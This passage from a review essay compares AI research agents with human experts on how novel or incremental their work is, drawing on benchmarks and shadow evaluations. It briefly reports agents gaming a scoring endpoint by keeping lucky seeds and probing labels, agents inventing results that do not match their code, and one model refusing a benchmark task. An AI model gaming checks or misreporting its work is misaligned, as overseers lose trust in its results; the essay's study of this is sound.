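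Disagreement between reviewers matters less when there are many reviews. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 6,000 blind comparisons of AI-generated proposals, made by 105 computer scientists. Experts who judged the same pair agreed on which proposal was more novel only 54.4% of the time, but leaving out half of the experts hardly changed the overall ranking of models and agents. The study included no human proposals, so it doesn't show how they would have ranked.

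A bias that most reviewers share does not average out in this way. Such a bias could arise if reviewers can tell which proposals a machine wrote, because they might mark those proposals down if they distrust AI or up if they expect it to be inventive. Reviewers could often tell in Zhong and colleagues' study. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four human reviewers correctly identified 79% of the AI-written proposals and 72% of the human ones.

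In the largest study of expert preferences, by Bao and colleagues, 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated hypotheses based on their own papers and said how willing they would be to adopt each one. The scientists favored hypotheses they thought were probably true. Each extra point for probability was associated with a 0.31-point increase in willingness to adopt, compared with 0.12 for novelty and 0.13 for feasibility.

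Authors also favored ideas like their own. For each 0.1 increase in a hypothesis's cosine similarity to their own, they typically rated it about 0.3 points more probable and 0.2 points more feasible, but 0.3 points less novel, on a nine-point scale. Even among hypotheses with the same ratings, they were more willing to adopt the ones closer to their own work.

Some of this comes from knowledge rather than prejudice, because the researchers had already studied the question. They had good reason to consider a hypothesis like theirs probable, and they could hardly find it new. But the preference for probable ideas suggests that human scientists are fairly cautious when choosing their own projects.

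The machine learning reviewers at Stanford had different priorities. Their overall scores were strongly correlated with novelty (0.73) and excitement (0.85), and hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). This may be a difference between fields, but the two groups were also answering different questions. The scientists were considering what they would adopt, while the Stanford reviewers were scoring a proposal that somebody else would carry out, which may have given them less reason to worry about feasibility.

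Bao and colleagues also tested whether models would propose that an effect does not exist. All 26 models, including two that could search the web, did this less often than the human authors. A machine learning equivalent would be a project to show that a popular training trick makes no difference. Such a project can change what the whole field does even if it is a small technical step, but it would probably not score well on novelty.

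Bao and colleagues studied other sciences and left out arXiv, where most machine learning preprints appear, partly because language models have trained on so much of it. Applying their results to machine learning is therefore a guess, though a reasonable one. If machine learning reviewers also judge novelty partly by how much an idea differs from their own thinking, they will tend to underrate the novelty of ideas from people with similar training. In the 2024 Stanford study, 24 of the 79 reviewers had also contributed ideas, although none reviewed their own. The human ideas may have looked less novel partly because the reviewers could imagine having had them. Comparing each reviewer's own papers with the ideas they scored would show how much of the 0.8-point gap comes from familiarity.

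## Agents and experts on the same problem with the same time and compute

In the 2024 Stanford study, people and an agent worked on the same topics, but each person wrote one idea in a few hours while the agent produced thousands of drafts. Other studies matched the conditions more closely by giving experts and agents the same problem, in some cases on the same hardware, and scoring the results. The best agents now match or beat experts at improving a score within a fixed budget. One of these studies also compared the kinds of solution that experts and agents submitted and found that neither had invented a new method.

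### What has to match

Agents and people work under *matched constraints* when they have the same problem, information, time, compute and goal. A difference in any of these can make one side look more cautious than it is.

The starting code is part of the problem, because someone who receives a working program will usually improve it, but would have to choose a design if they started from an empty file. The available information, including papers, earlier solutions and help from AI, also affects the approach. For example, a person or agent who can read the solution that holds the current record will probably build on it.

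Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *RE-Bench* that agents could generate and test solutions more than ten times as fast as human experts, so an agent can make many more attempts in the same time. This advantage shrinks when compute is scarce. If each experiment occupies the only processor for two hours, neither an agent nor an expert can run more than four in eight hours, and the agent's speed mostly gives it more time to think between experiments.

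When agents and experts get the same compute, their total costs usually differ. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) calculated that one attempt by an expert cost $9,123, mostly in salary, and one by the best model cost $282. For the cost of one expert attempt, the model could have made 32.

The goal and the reward also affect how incremental the work is. A person who is paid for the highest score has little reason to try something that will probably fail, while a person who hopes to publish needs something new.

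### Taking the best of several attempts

Many comparisons keep only the best of several attempts, which changes how much risk is worth taking. Suppose a cautious researcher always gains 1 point, while a bold one gains 5 points in a tenth of attempts and nothing in the rest. With one attempt each, the cautious researcher wins 90% of the time. If each makes $k$ independent attempts and only the best counts, the bold researcher wins whenever at least one attempt succeeds. With success probability $p = 0.1$ and eight attempts, the chance of that is

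$$1-(1-p)^k = 1-0.9^8 = 0.57$$

The bold researcher now wins more than half the time, so a person with a single attempt has good reason to take less risk than an agent scored on the best of eight runs.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but an agent that keeps repeating itself effectively has fewer attempts. It also assumes that someone can tell which attempt is best. Picking the best is easy with an automatic score but hard with research ideas, which the Stanford agent ranked barely better than chance.

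### Two early benchmarks

RE-Bench is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how much the time budget can matter. Wijk and colleagues, most of whom worked at the evaluation group METR, built seven machine learning engineering tasks. One was to write a faster *kernel*, the low-level code that carries out a calculation on a graphics processor. Experts and agents received the same starting solution and hardware, and a way to score their progress. The 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. The agents ran on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024.

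With two hours in total for each task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 they scored twice as high as the best agent. The experts' 32-hour score was the best of four attempts by different people, whereas an agent's repeated attempts all came from the same model, so part of the experts' advantage may have come from the variety among them. The experts could also use language models, as *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out, so their scores don't measure what people can do without AI.

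Wijk and colleagues report that most of the agents' solutions scored close to zero, yet both models found kernels that beat those of all nine experts who tried that task. An agent that only made safe improvements would be unlikely to produce so many failures and a few large successes. But some of the failures may have been caused by broken code and not by trying ambitious ideas.

MLRC-Bench, another test of older models, compared agents with the winners of research competitions. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *MLRC-BENCH*, took seven problems from competitions at machine learning and related conferences, such as predicting rainfall from satellite data. They measured how much of the gap between a simple baseline and the top human entry an agent closed:

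$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{s_{\text{agent}}-s_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{top human}}-s_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The best agent closed 9.3% of the gap on average. Most of that came from rainfall prediction, where it closed 43.1% and similar solutions were easy to find online. It averaged 3.7% on the other six problems.

The agents and humans worked under very unequal conditions. The agents usually had five hours per attempt and kept the best of eight attempts. The human score came from the best entrant in a competition, who presumably had much longer.

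As the agents refined their solutions, the code grew longer and slower without a matching gain in performance. That looks like incremental work, but the agents had trouble making ideas work as well as coming up with good ones. When Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues gave an agent running on GPT-4o ideas from leading human solutions, its average fell from 5.4% to 3.5%. In a separate test with repeated attempts, however, human ideas made an agent more likely to close at least 5% of the gap. The agents' low scores therefore reflect both problems, and the benchmark can't show how much each contributed.

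### TasteVal

TasteVal, published in October 2026, comes closest to a matched comparison between experts and recent models. Jaffe and Sherburn designed it to measure how well a researcher chooses and interprets experiments, separately from programming skill, so neither the experts nor the models write code. They describe each experiment in words, and a coding agent that always runs on Claude Opus 4.8 carries it out and reports the results.

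The eight tasks cover areas such as choosing data to train a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each participant could use one H100, a high-end graphics processor, for 40 hours within an overall limit of 120 hours. The 24 experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours beforehand studying the relevant literature, and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

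The main measure is the *compute multiplier*. It compares an expert and a model at the lower of their two final scores, $s$:

$$M = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

$C(s)$ is the processor time a participant needed to reach score $s$. The participant with the lower final score counts as having used the whole budget. With a 40-hour budget, the multiplier is 2 if the expert finishes with the lower score and the model reached that score after 20 hours. It is 0.25 if the model finishes with the lower score and the expert reached that score after 10 hours.

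Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times per task and took the geometric mean, first over runs and then over tasks. With this mean, multipliers of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1. They compared the newest models with an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and converted the results to the human scale.

The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results differed widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks, but scoring everyone on the other seven gave almost the same multiplier, 2.25.

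Opus 5.5's lead in final scores was much smaller. It improved on a deliberately weak baseline 1.14 times as much as the experts did (interval 1.01 to 1.31). Recent models have mostly become faster at reaching a given result. Across models, the compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the relative final score has doubled only about every 15 months.

The human baseline was demanding because it was the best of at least two expert attempts at each task, while each model's score was an average. But the tasks could be scored quickly and reliably, which probably helped the models. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the validation data and scoring rule on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, that drop could be due to chance. The experts had worked with the score available, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would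 compare with experts working without it.

### The solutions that experts and models submitted

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a language model, Fable 5.0, search the literature and sort submissions into four classes. These are the shares for the human experts:

| Class | Meaning | Expert submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | An existing recipe, perhaps with new settings | 20% |
| Composed | A new combination of known parts | 72% |
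| Modified | At least one known part with a changed structure | 8% |
| Invented | At least one part absent from the literature | 0% |

The researchers labeled none of the 540 model submissions as invented either. Most submissions from runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5 were tuned, and most from better runs were composed. Modified submissions were rare in older models, at most one in 30. The researchers also checked about 1,600 experiments, including failed ones, from the models' best runs and found no inventions.

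This is the most direct evidence so far on whether agents are more incremental than experts under similar conditions, and it suggests that the better agents are not much more incremental. But the human sample is small. The percentages fit a total of about 25 submissions, so the 8% is probably two submissions. Jaffe and Sherburn also labeled only the experts' official submissions, so they would have missed any new method that an expert tried and dropped. "Composed" is also a broad class, like "synthesis" in Chen and colleagues' labels.

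The short budget may explain why the experts were so conventional. Suppose testing a new method takes 25 processor hours. An expert with 40 hours can run only one full test, even if the method nearly works. Known methods are quicker to try, and a sensible combination of them will usually produce a respectable score. Jaffe and Sherburn also designed the tasks so that an expert could far exceed the weak baseline within 40 hours, which favors problems on which known methods work well.

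The rules for describing experiments may also have discouraged new methods. An automatic monitor rejected descriptions that were too vague or specified low-level code, and a new method takes more explaining than a familiar one. The same experts might be much bolder with a year and no monitor. Giving some of them ten times the budget would show how much of their caution came from the test.

Experts and models worked differently. The strongest experts first measured how much a score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A researcher who skips this check can accumulate small changes that do nothing, like the lucky seed in Karpathy's chart. The experts also canceled about five experiments per run, compared with fewer than one for Fable 5.1, which tended to bundle several training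 runs into one experiment.

### Nine agents against two researchers

Some larger experiments gave agents days to work and many more attempts. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied a problem in which a weaker model labels the training data for a stronger one. The goal is for the stronger model to perform as well as it would with correct labels. If the weaker model is right 60% of the time and the stronger one would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the stronger model to 70% has recovered half of the gap.

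Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes the four methods as among the most promising in earlier research, so the human baseline was not deliberately weak.

But the two researchers' job was to tune existing methods, while the agents could try anything and had the researchers' code to start from. The agents also worked for 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours.

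Agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this by training with many random seeds and keeping the luckiest result. Others changed one answer at a time and used the change in score to work out the correct label. Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the agents' methods on new data. The best one worked on both mathematics and coding problems, and the other worked only on mathematics. Another leading method gave no clear improvement in Anthropic's full-scale training system.

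The agents do not seem to have been especially cautious in their choice of approaches. They succeeded with many that the researchers had expected to fail. One method, which Wen and colleagues describe as alien, kept only the training examples whose labels were consistent with the stronger model's measure of which texts were similar. The method that recovered 93% of the gap was closer to a recombination of a known way of reading a model's internal activity and a known search technique.

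However, the agents had help varying their approaches, because each agent in the more successful setup started with a different broad research direction. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as having a model learn from its own answers, and made slower progress. In Zhong and colleagues' study, the agents' proposals also became more varied when each agent received a topic.

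Anthropic reports that in later work on faults in trained models, such as deception and flattery, its agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. People chose which faults to fix in this work too.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. In one track, contestants keep the model and data fixed and change only the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the model during training) and related settings. They try to reach a target score in the fewest training steps.

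Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which agents made about 10,000 runs, using 14,000 hours of processor time. The best agent needed 2,930 training steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. It built heavily on the human entries. Staff intervened about 100 times.

Prime Intellect also ran a version in which every idea had to pass a novelty check, and the agents failed to improve on the baseline. This supports the complaint that agents struggle to invent new methods. But the human contestants did not have to pass a novelty check, and most new optimizers people think of presumably fail too.

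Poor testing may have made the agents look more conservative than their ideas were. When they tried a new optimizer, they did not always readjust basic settings such as the learning rate, so a promising but unfamiliar method could lose to a familiar one that earlier contestants had tuned.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports a second experiment, with 153 runs across 18 models and no internet access. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and the latest claimed human record was 2,600. The best run, by Fable 5, reduced the count to 2,726 steps after 8.7 days, closing 82% of the gap. No run produced a fundamentally new method.

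Fable 5 overcame one limit of the simplest research loops. After single changes stopped helping, it tested pairs of changes that made the result worse individually but better together. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent could not do this. They blamed the rule it followed, and they were probably right.

The human record in this comparison came from a community whose members could read one another's work, while each agent run was isolated. On another track of the speedrun, 36 people submitted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 (METR, 2026). The list leaves out their failed ideas, so it can't show how often they tried something bold. In a separate analysis of optimization research, METR warns that AI contributions are hard to measure relative to human effort and that people mostly report successes.

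### Who chose the problem

All of these studies test how agents choose an approach and experiments for a problem that someone else chose. They provide almost no evidence about how agents choose problems, so an agent could do well in every study and still pick trivial problems when left to itself.

In METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of those abilities are still improving exponentially, but that the models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

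One of the judgment tasks was to design new evaluations of AI systems, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Designing an evaluation involves deciding what is worth measuring, so it is closer to choosing a research problem than improving a score is. But the result doesn't show that the models were cautious, because a design can be useless if it is trivial or if it is too ambitious to carry out.

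*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested the choice between projects more directly, using 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers about the better proposal in 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers agreed with each other in an estimated 77% of pairs. The model was therefore worse than other experts at predicting what experts value, but this doesn't necessarily show that it is cautious, because experts may sometimes prefer the more cautious project.

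None of the comparisons so far matched every condition:

| Comparison | Similar for both sides | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ideas and published papers | Research area or earlier literature | Time, compute, attempts and goal |
| Stanford idea study, 2024 | Topic, template and limits on the project | Working time, number of drafts and reward |
| Stanford follow-up, 2025 | Time limit, reviewers and people carrying out the projects | How the ideas were written and selected |
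| RE-Bench | Problem, starting code, hardware and total hours | Working speed, money, and length and number of attempts |
| MLRC-Bench | Problem and score | Time and attempts, with agents facing the top human entry |
| TasteVal | Problem, coding agent, compute, time limit and score | Money, paid reading time, and best human attempt against average model run |
| Weak-to-strong training | Problem and score | Starting code, working hours, attempts and freedom to try new methods |
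| Speedrun with public entries | Problem, score and access to earlier records | Compute, attempts and help from staff |
| Speedrun without internet | Problem and score | Information, time, compute and number of contributors |

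## Open-ended projects judged against workshop and conference papers

In TasteVal and the speedrun, someone else chose the problem and a score measured progress. An agent with an open-ended question has to decide which ideas deserve more time and when it has answered the question. If it produces a minor paper, it may have chosen a minor project at the start, switched from an ambitious project to an easier one, or stuck with an ambitious project and failed. The resulting papers can look much the same, but only the first case fits the complaint that agents prefer small, safe research. Researchers need the agent's plans and logs to tell which happened.

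### Six days on an unpublished question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called a *shadow evaluation*. An agent works on the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and that paper's authors then review the agent's work as if it were a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

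They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. For each, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, including a one-day extension, to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. It also had $3,000 of model credit, separate GPU credit and full web access.

One question concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data such as medical records. Its accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from the examples it was given. The agent had to design an alarm that would detect harmful changes in the data, ignore harmless ones, and use a property specific to this type of model.

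The agent started with its most ambitious ideas, which were to look for warning signs inside the model, such as changes in how the model used its examples. Within 14 hours it had tried six approaches and dropped them all after small tests, mostly on data with artificial changes. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of trying a seventh approach, it set out to show that no alarm of this kind could work.

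It was persistent in other ways. When four rented machines kept crashing, it found the cause and fixed it. When repeating the experiment on a second model seemed to overturn its negative result, it checked the statistics and found an error. It revised its paper through ten rounds of AI review, all ending in a "weak reject", and mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. It finished with more than half of its model credit unspent.

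Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, gave the paper 1 out of 6, a strong reject. He objected that a few failed signals can't show that no signal works. The paper also proposed a general alarm based on the model's confidence in its answers, which he considered a copy of published methods. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data and 0.60 on real ones.

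The agent's original project of inventing an alarm specific to one type of model was not incremental, but the agent ended up with an incremental result, a known alarm that works on any model.

### How weak tests lead to small results

Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents always began with their most ambitious hypothesis and rejected ideas on thin evidence, so they ended up with the weakest one. This can happen even if an agent has no preference for small ideas. Suppose a researcher has four ideas that would all work, tests them from most to least ambitious, and keeps the first one that passes. If a test recognizes a working idea with probability $p$, the chance of rejecting the three most ambitious ideas is

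$$(1-p)^3$$

This chance is 34% with a weak test that recognizes 30% of working ideas, and 0.1% with a thorough test that recognizes 90%. The effect is even stronger if ambitious ideas need larger tests to show that they work.

That calculation assumes the ambitious ideas were good, which is doubtful for the TabPFN project. Nguyen wrote that, in his experience, the signals the agent tried don't work. The agent therefore seems to have been right to drop them, even if its tests were too small to justify the decision. Better tests would probably still have left it needing a new idea, and its more serious mistake was to stop looking for one.

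In the other project, the agent studied whether a language model's personality can be described as a position in a space of traits and controlled by adjusting the model's weights. It planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but stopped exploring after five hours because the first method showed some promise. Its intended main finding, that trained traits would carry over to untrained behavior, then failed an early test. The agent replaced it with another claim, which a later comparison with a rival method overturned.

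David Africa, an author of the original paper, gave this one 2 out of 6 overall but 3 out of 4 for originality. The agent committed prematurely, and Africa observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one." During the extra day, the agent made one last large attempt, a nine-hour test of a new method, which was more ambitious but failed.

Researchers from both original projects considered the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. This judgment was informal and covered only two projects, and humans had already chosen the questions. But it is one of the few comparisons between agents and human researchers at the stage of choosing an approach, and it gives no sign that the agents were more incremental.

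### A second model and the missing human

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model and the company's own agent program. The model also produced a negative result without a new method, and AI reviewers rejected its drafts. The researchers concluded that it had reproduced many of the same failures.

In the second run, however, the agent failed in a different way. It spent most of its $3,000 moving between hypotheses before it began a larger test of one. The money ran out after just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. This run supports the finding that agents struggle with this question, but it is weaker evidence that they retreat too soon, because the agent came closer to exploring for too long than to settling too early.

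The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the research questions in their own way. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. All of this could have lowered the scores, but it would not explain concrete faults. For example, both papers exceeded the page limit, and the personality study relied on five traits that the agent seemed to have picked by hand.

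Technical problems may have contributed too. The control program had to reset the agent 14 times in the main TabPFN run, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. The personality project had similar problems with only five resets, so resets are probably not the main explanation. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not simply report failure, which may have encouraged them to present failed experiments as negative results.

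The largest gap is that no human researcher attempted either question under the same limits. The original researchers had months and used far more processor time. A doctoral student with six days might also have dropped several ideas and written up a negative result.

### What a workshop acceptance shows

Workshop papers are a lower standard than conference papers. In 2025, The AI Scientist's developers submitted three papers by its newer version, The AI Scientist-v2, to an ICLR workshop. Reviewers did not know which papers were AI-generated. One of the three scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed in advance.

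If each AI paper had a 70% chance, matching the workshop's acceptance rate, the probability that at most one of the three would pass is

$$0.3^3 + 3 \times 0.7 \times 0.3^2 = 0.22$$

The result is therefore compatible with a system as good as the average workshop author, but also with a much weaker one. If each paper had only a 20% chance of passing, at least one of the three would still pass about half the time.

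The developers also picked the three papers from the system's output rather than submitting a random sample. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, quotes them as saying they "selected the most promising complete output" for submission. Human researchers also choose which of their projects to submit, but few have dozens of finished papers to choose from. Kirgis and colleagues point out that AI papers are cheap to produce, so a developer could submit many and report only the acceptances. An acceptance is much more informative if the developer also reports how many papers the system wrote and how many of them were discarded by people.

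The same applies to Zochi, a system from the company Intology. One of its papers, which used tree search to get language models to break their safety rules, was accepted to the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. The main proceedings are more selective than a workshop, but people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. A single acceptance also doesn't show how many attempts failed. Even if that number were known, acceptance would mainly show that reviewers found the work sound and interesting enough, and the NeurIPS experiments showed that reviewers often disagree about that.

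### A conference for AI authors

Agents4Science 2025 was an online conference that required an AI to be the main author of every paper. Its organizers, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), describe the results in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*. The conference received 253 complete submissions and accepted 48. Three language models reviewed every paper, and human experts reviewed only the 79 with the best scores.

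The human co-authors reported how much of the work AI had done. Papers in which AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of acceptances. By a rough calculation, the conference accepted 12% of these papers and 21% of the others. But the 12% represents only about seven accepted papers, so the difference could be due to chance.

People contributed more to hypotheses and experimental design than to analysis and writing. Several co-authors complained that the models lacked creativity, and one wrote that the AI "struggled to generate novel or complex experimental ideas" beyond its templates. But the form asked about limitations, so co-authors who were impressed by the AI's ideas had less reason to say so. The conference also had no papers written by people alone, so it is unclear whether human authors would have received the same criticism.

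### Agents that formulate their own questions

Fujimura avoided the selection problem by reporting all five runs of the final version of his system. A human described the research area in a sentence or two, as societal problems that an agent could study with open data. The agent, which ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, then wrote at least 15 candidate questions per run, chose one and studied it on a laptop, with up to 12 hours to finish a draft. For one paper, the agent investigated whether yearly summaries of satellite images could help detect changes in tree cover.

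Two AI reviewers each read every paper twice. They judged whether it would be accepted at a workshop with an acceptance rate of about 70%:

| Reviewer | Workshop: yes | Workshop: borderline | Average novelty (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10 of 10 reviews | 0 | 3.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 3 of 10 reviews | 7 of 10 reviews | 2.2 |

In 19 of the 20 reviews, the reviewer also considered the main answer partly predictable from the study's design, which suggests that the questions were somewhat safe. But the reviewers did not score any human workshop papers under the same instructions, and those papers might have received similar scores. Fujimura calls the assessments uncalibrated.

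The agents' research directions depended heavily on the instructions. In 13 earlier development runs, Fujimura varied the wording that set the research area. When the area was computer science, the agents studied subjects such as caches and document retrieval. In one of these runs, seven of 15 candidates concerned storage, compression, caching or duplicate data. The instructions had set similar limits on the run itself, and the agent seems to have taken its topics from its own working conditions.

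Fujimura then replaced the field with a hint about societal problems, and 14 of the next 15 candidates concerned society. He changed other instructions at the same time, so the hint may not explain the whole shift. Still, a developer whose agent chooses a dull topic should check the prompt before attributing the choice to the model.

The final studies were still repetitive in the new area. Four of the five used summaries of satellite images, although no run had access to another. This is partly because the agents had to find a recent technology with public outputs and answers they could check. Those requirements make a project more tractable but rule out many questions.

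### Papers that score like accepted ones

Some studies compare agents' papers directly with human conference papers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three commercial agents write 117 papers on 13 computer science topics for about $9 each. The agents worked within a simple control program called ResearchArena, which is unrelated to a sabotage benchmark of the same name. An AI system, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, scored their papers and 200 human submissions to ICLR 2025 from the manuscripts alone:

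| Papers | Average score (0 to 10) |
|---|---|
| Accepted human papers | 5.59 |
| Claude Code | 5.45 |
| Rejected human papers | 5.34 |
| Codex | 4.93 |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 |

Claude Code's papers seem to match the average ICLR submission, but the AI reviewer's scores for accepted and rejected human papers differed by only 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 points for human reviewers' scores of the same papers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also read the AI reviews and labeled each one as an acceptance or a rejection. By these labels, the AI reviewer accepted 41% of Claude Code's papers, compared with 52% of the rejected human papers and 76% of the accepted ones.

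When other AI reviewers could inspect the code and logs, scores fell by another 0.4 to 0.9 points. Zhang, Wang and colleagues then examined all 117 papers themselves and concluded that none was good enough for a top conference. They did not check the code behind the human papers, some of which might also have lost points if they had. They focused on whether the experiments were honest and adequate, so their verdict doesn't show that the ideas were incremental.

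*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from a paper accepted at a leading conference, looks for limitations in its method and tries to beat its results. Nam and colleagues report that the system succeeded on 86 of 107 problems, with a median gain of 7.7%, and that AI reviewers scored its papers higher than the average accepted paper from ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025.

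One of the two AI reviewers had also guided revisions of the drafts. The other was the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had played no part in developing the system. It gave these scores:

| Source of the problems | Human papers | ScientistTwo's papers |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 5.2 (5 papers) | 5.4 (4 papers) |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 5.5 (38 papers) | 5.6 (33 papers) |
| ICML 2026 spotlights | 6.1 (64 papers) | 5.7 (49 papers) |

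Across all three conferences, the human papers averaged about 5.8 and ScientistTwo's papers 5.7. The system's average leaves out the 21 problems on which it failed. None of these small differences means much, because the same AI reviewer barely distinguished accepted from rejected papers in the previous study.

The human evaluation is more informative. Nine experienced reviewers compared 33 of ScientistTwo's papers with human papers and rated the two sets equal overall. They preferred ScientistTwo's choice of comparisons and datasets but slightly preferred the methods in the human papers. They did not rate novelty separately.

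In one project, ScientistTwo worked on forecasting systems that look up similar past sequences to improve a prediction. It added a small component that splits those sequences into slow trends and fast fluctuations and sets how much weight to give each. This reduced the average squared error from 0.194 to 0.189, about 2.5%. That is a small advance on existing work, but many accepted human papers make similar ones. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not yet reach spotlight level, and they want future versions to go beyond "local algorithmic refinements".

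ScientistTwo and the agents in the main shadow evaluations both used Claude Opus 4.8, and ScientistTwo's average cost of $3,765 per paper was close to the other agents' $3,000 allowance. Yet Nam and colleagues report that ScientistTwo's papers were on par with accepted ones, while the shadow evaluations ended in clear rejections. The reviewers, control programs and tasks all differed. ScientistTwo always had an existing method to improve and results to beat, whereas the other agents had to work out what would count as an answer.

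ScientistTwo also has a partial remedy for early retreat. It tests its most novel ideas first, and in later rounds it tries untested original ideas alongside refinements of earlier attempts, so a few early failures don't leave it with only modest variations.

### Telling the three routes apart

The clearest example of agents choosing incremental work comes from an industrial project. In *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems*, Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi (2026) asked agents to improve a search system that takes a report of a telephone network fault and finds a document about the same incident. The agents' best system put a correct document first 34% of the time, compared with 38% for the best human-designed system and 25% for an earlier one that combined several models.

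The agents achieved this mostly by adjusting settings, such as the maximum document length and the mix of training examples. The best human system also generated extra training data, combined models and reordered the search results in a second step. No agent tried any of these techniques, even in the runs where Min and colleagues told the agents about them.

The setup probably encouraged some of this caution. The single agents followed a version of Karpathy's loop, which keeps a change if it improves the result, and they mostly switched between options that the researchers had listed. Teams of agents with separate areas to explore also mainly tuned settings. Min and colleagues stress that their comparison is not controlled, since the agents started from human-made data and code. The human team also had more time for larger changes, since its project took about ten months and the agents' project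 took ten weeks.

The agent chose an even smaller project in Fujimura's first development run, which had no assigned field and no procedure for choosing a question. It listed two ideas, picked an exact calculation for a classic probability problem and finished in about 12 minutes, although it had three hours. This was one run of an early setup, but the agent did not choose the small project because an earlier experiment had failed.

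More recent models show related habits. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. An agent that keeps its first attempt may produce modest work without having rejected a better idea. However, Epoch's work is mostly analysis, which differs from inventing machine learning methods.

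The ResearchArena papers show how agents can reach weak results from very different plans:

| | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned experiments per paper | 5.7 | 10.6 | 13.2 |
| Papers with too little evidence | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Papers that departed from the plan | 21% | 18% | 33% |
| Papers whose claims did not match the code or results | 5% | 31% | 77% |

Codex seems to have chosen small projects, since it planned few experiments and often presented its papers as pilot studies. Kimi Code planned the most experiments but failed to carry out many of its plans and often invented results, so it seems instead to have attempted large projects and failed at them.

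But a project can include many experiments and still lack an ambitious idea. The study's project page, *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?*, describes many of Kimi Code's ideas as repackaged existing work. Codex's pilot studies could matter if they tested an assumption that many other researchers rely on.

These differences affect what developers should try to fix. An agent that chooses small projects may need a different assignment, though the telecom project shows that just mentioning larger options may not be enough. An agent that retreats from a large project needs better tests and a reason to return to ideas it has not tried. An agent that attempts a large project and fails needs to get better at carrying out its plans, and encouraging it to be bolder could make its papers worse.

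Human researchers also choose small projects, abandon large ones and fail. None of these studies recorded the ideas that the human authors dropped, so they can't show whether agents abandon large projects sooner than people do.

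## How much machine learning progress comes from small improvements

Schmidgall, Moor and Clark all believe that progress comes mostly from small improvements. Researchers have studied this most carefully in language model training, where they estimate that a handful of changes account for most of the gain in efficiency. But in one public contest, people have made training about 30 times as fast, mostly through small improvements.

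### Measuring algorithmic progress

*Algorithmic progress* is the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If an old method needs compute $C_{\text{old}}(s)$ to reach score $s$ and a new one needs $C_{\text{new}}(s)$, the gain is

$$G = \frac{C_{\text{old}}(s)}{C_{\text{new}}(s)}$$

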